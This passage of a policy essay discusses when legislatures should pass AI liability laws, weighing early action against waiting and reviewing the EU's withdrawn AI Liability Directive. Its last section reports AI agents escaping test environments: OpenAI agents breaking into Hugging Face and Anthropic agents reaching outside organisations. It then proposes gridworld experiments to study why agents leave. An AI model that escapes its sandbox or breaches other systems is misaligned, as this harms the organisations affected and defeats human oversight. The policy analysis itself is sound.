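| Duty to keep training records | 0.5 | 2 | 20% |

Different rules therefore need different amounts of evidence, so a legislature can't judge whether the evidence is strong enough until it has specified the rule. A legislature that considers the danger 40% likely should already require companies to keep records, but should not ban the software.

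*Real Options Theory for Law Makers* concludes that the less precise a law is, the sooner legislatures should pass it. Legislatures could act early to impose a general duty to test learning systems carefully, because courts can adapt that duty to what researchers discover. A rule that specified which tests to run might soon be out of date.

Waiting also assumes that the legislature can still act later without undue difficulty. Bocconi University's *When to Step in* describes a study by Marco Ottaviani and Abraham Wickelgren of whether regulators should decide before a business activity begins or afterwards. Deciding afterwards works well when the activity is easy to reverse. But companies can deliberately make reversal difficult, for example by merging two platforms so thoroughly that they are hard to separate. A seller could similarly make its pricing program hard to remove by building its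 stock control and deliveries around it.

The calculation also assumes that a year of waiting settles the question. If there is only a one in ten chance that it will, and the legislature will pass the rule anyway if it learns nothing, the threshold for acting now falls from 62.5% to about 14%, because nine times out of ten the delay would not prevent a needless rule. Waiting is worth little unless somebody is collecting evidence, which is difficult if companies are free to delete their training records.

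### Who pays for a delay

These sums add up costs without showing who bears them. Gersen and Posner (2007), in *Timing Rules and Legal Institutions*, argue that a law's timing can matter as much as its content, because it determines when the benefits arrive and therefore who receives them. If a legislature delays a rule on pricing software for a year, sellers keep the extra profit at the expense of this year's buyers, because the law will protect only later purchases.

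Gersen and Posner also defend rules that restrict when legislatures can act, because legislators have interests of their own and sometimes deliberate badly. The US Constitution, for instance, delays changes to congressional pay until after the next House election. A similar compulsory pause between an alarming incident and a vote might reduce haste, though it would also give companies more time to lobby.

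A law's start date affects behaviour before the law takes effect. In Fagan and Khan's model, lawmakers announce when a protective rule will start, and citizens decide how much to spend on precautions that make the rule more effective. The further away the date, the less they spend, so the best date is earlier than it would be if their spending did not depend on it. But lawmakers can also act too early. In one of Fagan and Khan's examples, a government that builds a sea wall too soon may put it in the wrong place or find that nobody needed it.

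A maker of heating controllers that expects strict liability in two years has a reason to put a frost rule in the model it is designing now. If it expects the law in 15 years, it can leave the problem to a later model. A legislature can therefore get some of a law's benefit before the law takes effect by passing it early and setting a later start date. The EU gave companies about two years' notice of its new product liability rules.

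### The case for acting early

Some losses are too small for victims to sue over, though people who favour waiting to legislate often assume that victims can sue in the meantime. If a pricing program adds €2 to each of 500,000 purchases, buyers lose €1 million, yet no buyer will hire a lawyer to recover €2. A group lawsuit can combine the claims, but only if the seller has broken a law, and sellers that reach high prices independently generally have not. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes a common pattern in which an innovation's benefits are immediate and go to identifiable people, while its harms are delayed and spread across many.

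Courts are also slow. Six years passed between Michael Coscia's spoofing orders and the appeal ruling on them, and Derek Mobley, who sued Workday in 2023, has still not had a trial. Some cases set no precedent because the parties settle, as they did over the app with AI characters.

New laws seldom apply to what has already happened. Criminal statutes in the United States and Europe cannot punish conduct that was lawful at the time, and new civil liability usually covers only later events or products. If a company releases one heating controller in the EU on 1 December 2026 and an identical one on 10 December, the old product liability law covers the first and the new law covers the second, even if both cause floods in 2031. Each year that a legislature delays a better law, another year's products are left outside it.

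By the time a victim wins a lawsuit, the developer may have no money. A small developer that closes in 2028 cannot pay a judgment in 2030, and a compulsory insurance law passed in 2030 would come too late to cover that judgment.

Not all of this supports liability legislation. A buyer who has lost €2 will not sue under a new statute either, so small losses spread across many buyers are a better argument for a regulator that can act for everyone. A liability law also doesn't help when the defendant can't pay, unless it requires insurance or minimum assets. The best reason to pass a liability law early is that it probably won't apply to products already sold.

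### The case for waiting

In *The Value of Waiting*, Rinehart (2025) compares a government's power to regulate later to a financial option, which gives its owner the right, but not the obligation, to act. He argues that passing a law now gives up that flexibility when legislators know least. He adds that the United States already has more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other governance documents relevant to AI, as well as consumer protection powers, product recalls and case law.

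Courts can adapt old law to new products without a new statute, as American courts did for a defective car in 1916 and an AI app in 2025. A trial court's mistaken ruling is also easier to correct than a mistaken statute, because an appeals court can overturn the ruling and other judges need not follow it.

Rinehart's argument is weaker for purely financial losses. The existing rules often prevent victims of such losses from recovering anything, and judges have reasons for keeping those rules. If legislatures leave this problem to the courts, it may not be solved for a long time.

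Another reason for caution is that researchers may misread experimental results. In 2020, the way pricing programs responded to a forced price cut looked like punishment, but the 2026 audit found that the test cannot establish punishment. If a legislature had banned "punishment strategies" in 2021, it might have banned something most of those programs were not doing. A law aimed at the high prices themselves would have depended less on the disputed interpretation.

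Even a correctly interpreted simulation may be weak evidence about real markets. Suppose a legislature thinks there is a 40% chance that a type of program does serious harm in practice, and a laboratory then finds that harm in a simulation. Suppose also that simulations show such a harm 90% of the time when it is real, and 60% of the time when it is not, because researchers tend to choose settings in which it can occur. Of 100 suspected harms, simulations would then show 36 of the 40 that are real and 36 of the 60 that are not. The experiment therefore raises the probability only from 40% to 50%.

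On the earlier figures, that would not justify liability that is hard to repeal, and liability that is easy to repeal was already worth having before the experiment. A field study with the same success rate but only 10% false alarms would raise the probability to 86%, enough for any rule in the table. (All these error rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for pricing or trading simulations.)

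### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) accepts that evidence is essential to AI policy but argues that setting too high a standard for it leads governments to neglect certain risks. Companies hold much of the evidence and choose what to disclose. Harms that are hard to measure or have never happened before also leave less evidence than familiar ones. Tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s used calls for more evidence to delay regulation, and the paper warns that AI companies may do the same.

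They conclude that the first laws should produce evidence. Their 15 regulatory goals include registering models, having independent experts assess risks, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. Another goal is to let courts compare a defendant's safety documentation with that of other developers, which would help a judge decide whether the defendant took reasonable care.

Rishi Bommasani and 19 co-authors are more optimistic about evidence-based policy. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (*Science*, 2025), they argue that scientific understanding should guide policy and that policy should speed up the production of evidence. They would encourage testing before release, require more openness about safety practices, and protect outside researchers who look for flaws.

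When legislatures should act depends a good deal on what counts as evidence. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, count modelling and simulations as evidence and say that legislators should consider more than harms that have already occurred. The experiments on pricing and trading programs would therefore qualify. A legislature that counted only observed harms would have little evidence beyond the study of German petrol stations and a few similar ones.

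Both groups would begin with much the same laws. Such laws impose little burden if they prove needless, and they make it more likely that legislators will learn something by waiting a year before passing a more burdensome rule. The groups disagree more about what to do if the evidence stays weak. Casper and colleagues would be suspicious of a demand for more evidence. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) instead proposes that a leading AI research conference should help scientists reach a common position, drawing on the example of the UN's climate panel.

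A consensus could take years, but a legislature may not need a complete one. Legislators could pass a law based on whether prices are too high before researchers agree on why simulated sellers overcharge, but they would need evidence that the same thing happens outside the laboratory.

### Expiry dates, reviews and triggers

A legislature can limit the harm from a mistaken law by giving it an expiry date. If a needless rule does the same harm each year, ending it after one year instead of five avoids 80% of the harm. In *Temporary Legislation*, Gersen (2007) recommends such laws for newly recognised risks because they make legislators reconsider the question when they have more information. The US Constitution similarly limits army funding to two years at a time, and Alexander Hamilton defended that limit because it would make Congress debate the need for an army again.

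Expiry dates do affect whether laws stay in force. Congress let a ten-year ban on certain assault weapons lapse in 2004, but in 2006 it renewed most of the temporary provisions of the USA PATRIOT Act, its main anti-terrorism law after the attacks of September 2001. Gersen admits that legislators may examine a temporary law less carefully, both when they first pass it and when they renew it.

Liability laws that expire raise an additional problem, because harm can appear long after a sale. Suppose a five-year law starts in 2027, a company sells a program in 2031 and the program causes harm in 2034. The law must specify whether the victim can still sue. A short-lived law may also fail to change the product, since a company might risk a few years of claims rather than pay for a redesign.

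A milder option is a review clause, which requires somebody to report on how the law is working but leaves the law in force unless the legislature changes it. This helps legislators learn, but it doesn't make mistakes much easier to reverse.

Delaying a law's start can make agreement easier. Fagan's *Political Paralysis and Timing Rules* discusses "sunrise" rules, which legislators pass now but take effect later, and the argument that politicians may accept a difficult reform that starts later even if they would reject one that starts immediately. A law can also have a trigger, so that it starts when an event occurs instead of on a set date. Fagan's *Legal cycles and stabilization rules* argues that legislatures have used a patchwork of repeals, amendments and new laws to handle conditions that rise and fall fairly predictably, and sets out how to design rules that take effect when specified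 conditions occur.

For pricing software, a statute could require price audits in any industry where the competition authority finds that margins rose by more than 10% after sellers adopted learning programs. Legislators could debate the figure before any industry knew the rule would apply to it. Well before this trigger could work, sellers would have to start telling the authority when they adopt a learning program. Otherwise the authority would have to infer adoption, as the researchers studying German petrol stations did. How the statute defines the trigger also matters, because a company that knows the threshold has a reason to stay just below it.

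### Why the EU dropped its liability proposal

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to link fault to harm. The proposal cautiously deferred the questions of strict liability and compulsory insurance to a review five years after countries had put the directive into national law.

In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement. Stanciuc describes the withdrawal as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make the EU more competitive. Commissioner Jozef Síkela defended the decision in the European Parliament on 22 October 2026. Soares (2026) reports in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* that he said the Commission had supported the directive but national governments were very reluctant. He added that the AI Act and the revised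 product liability law already covered some of the same ground.

None of these reasons is that the evidence of harm was too weak. The expected deadlock was a reason to spend legislative time elsewhere, but it had no bearing on whether victims needed the law. The argument about overlap is more relevant but only partly right. Brando Benifei, one of the AI Act's lead negotiators, points out that a fine can punish a company without compensating the person it harmed. The product liability law does compensate people, but it excludes businesses and purely financial losses.

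There is still a reasonable case for waiting. The revised product liability law is only now taking effect, so nobody knows how well its new rules on evidence will work. A directive is also hard to reverse, because up to 27 countries have to change their laws a second time. On the other hand, a needless presumption about causation would have done limited damage, since claimants would still have had to prove carelessness. Withdrawing the proposal also cancelled its planned review of strict liability, although the product liability law is due for its own review in 2030.

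The October debate divided the centrist parties that support the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen. Alex Agius Saliba, a vice-president of the Socialists and Democrats, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked for the directive to be reinstated. Kim van Sparrentak of the Greens wanted a liability act that would also cover the testing and development of AI. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member who led Parliament's work on simplifying the AI Act, replied that Europe already had a full set of rules and that its developers were falling behind American and Chinese competitors.

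The division does not follow party lines exactly. Axel Voss, a German conservative, called for an international inspection system modelled on the one for nuclear energy, with compulsory pre-release tests, incident reporting and liability requirements.

### After AI agents left their test environments

By then, the debate had largely shifted from possible harms to actual incidents. In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic also reported that its agents had reached external organisations during tests. In the October debate, the German Green Sergey Lagodinsky argued for stronger safeguards, citing agents that had escaped from their test environments.

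Product liability law handles these incidents badly because the harm occurred before anyone had sold a product. In the EU, an agent still being tested may not count as a product on the market or in service, and Hugging Face could not have claimed under the EU's product liability law anyway because it is a company. In Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, says that such experiments leave the public and European businesses without full protection.

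Stanciuc reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Henna Virkkunen, who heads the Commission's technology policy, maintained that the AI Act was enough to address the risks from autonomous agents. The Commission gained powers to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and has been questioning both companies about the incidents.

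In terms of the worked example, the incidents raised the probability that capable agents will break into other people's computer systems. They hardly changed the probability that pricing programs overcharge buyers or that trading programs mislead markets. A legislature that responds only to the incidents might write a law about hacking without addressing those financial losses.

The causes of the incidents also remain unclear. Each happened once, under conditions that nobody outside the company can fully reconstruct, and repeating one on the live internet would be dangerous. A simple learning system, however, can be trained thousands of times in isolation. For example, an experimenter could put a small learner in a grid with a gap in the outer wall. The experimenter could then vary the reward beyond the gap, or how often training penalised the learner for going through it, to find out which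 conditions make it leave.

This would help with the early half of Collingridge's dilemma, because a harm is easier to control once people understand how it happens. It could also make the risk foreseeable to developers who train larger systems with similar rewards. But a language-model agent might leave a test for a reason that couldn't apply to a lookup table, such as misunderstanding its instructions about where the test ends. To find out why it left, investigators would need the agent's logs and training records, which the companies hold.
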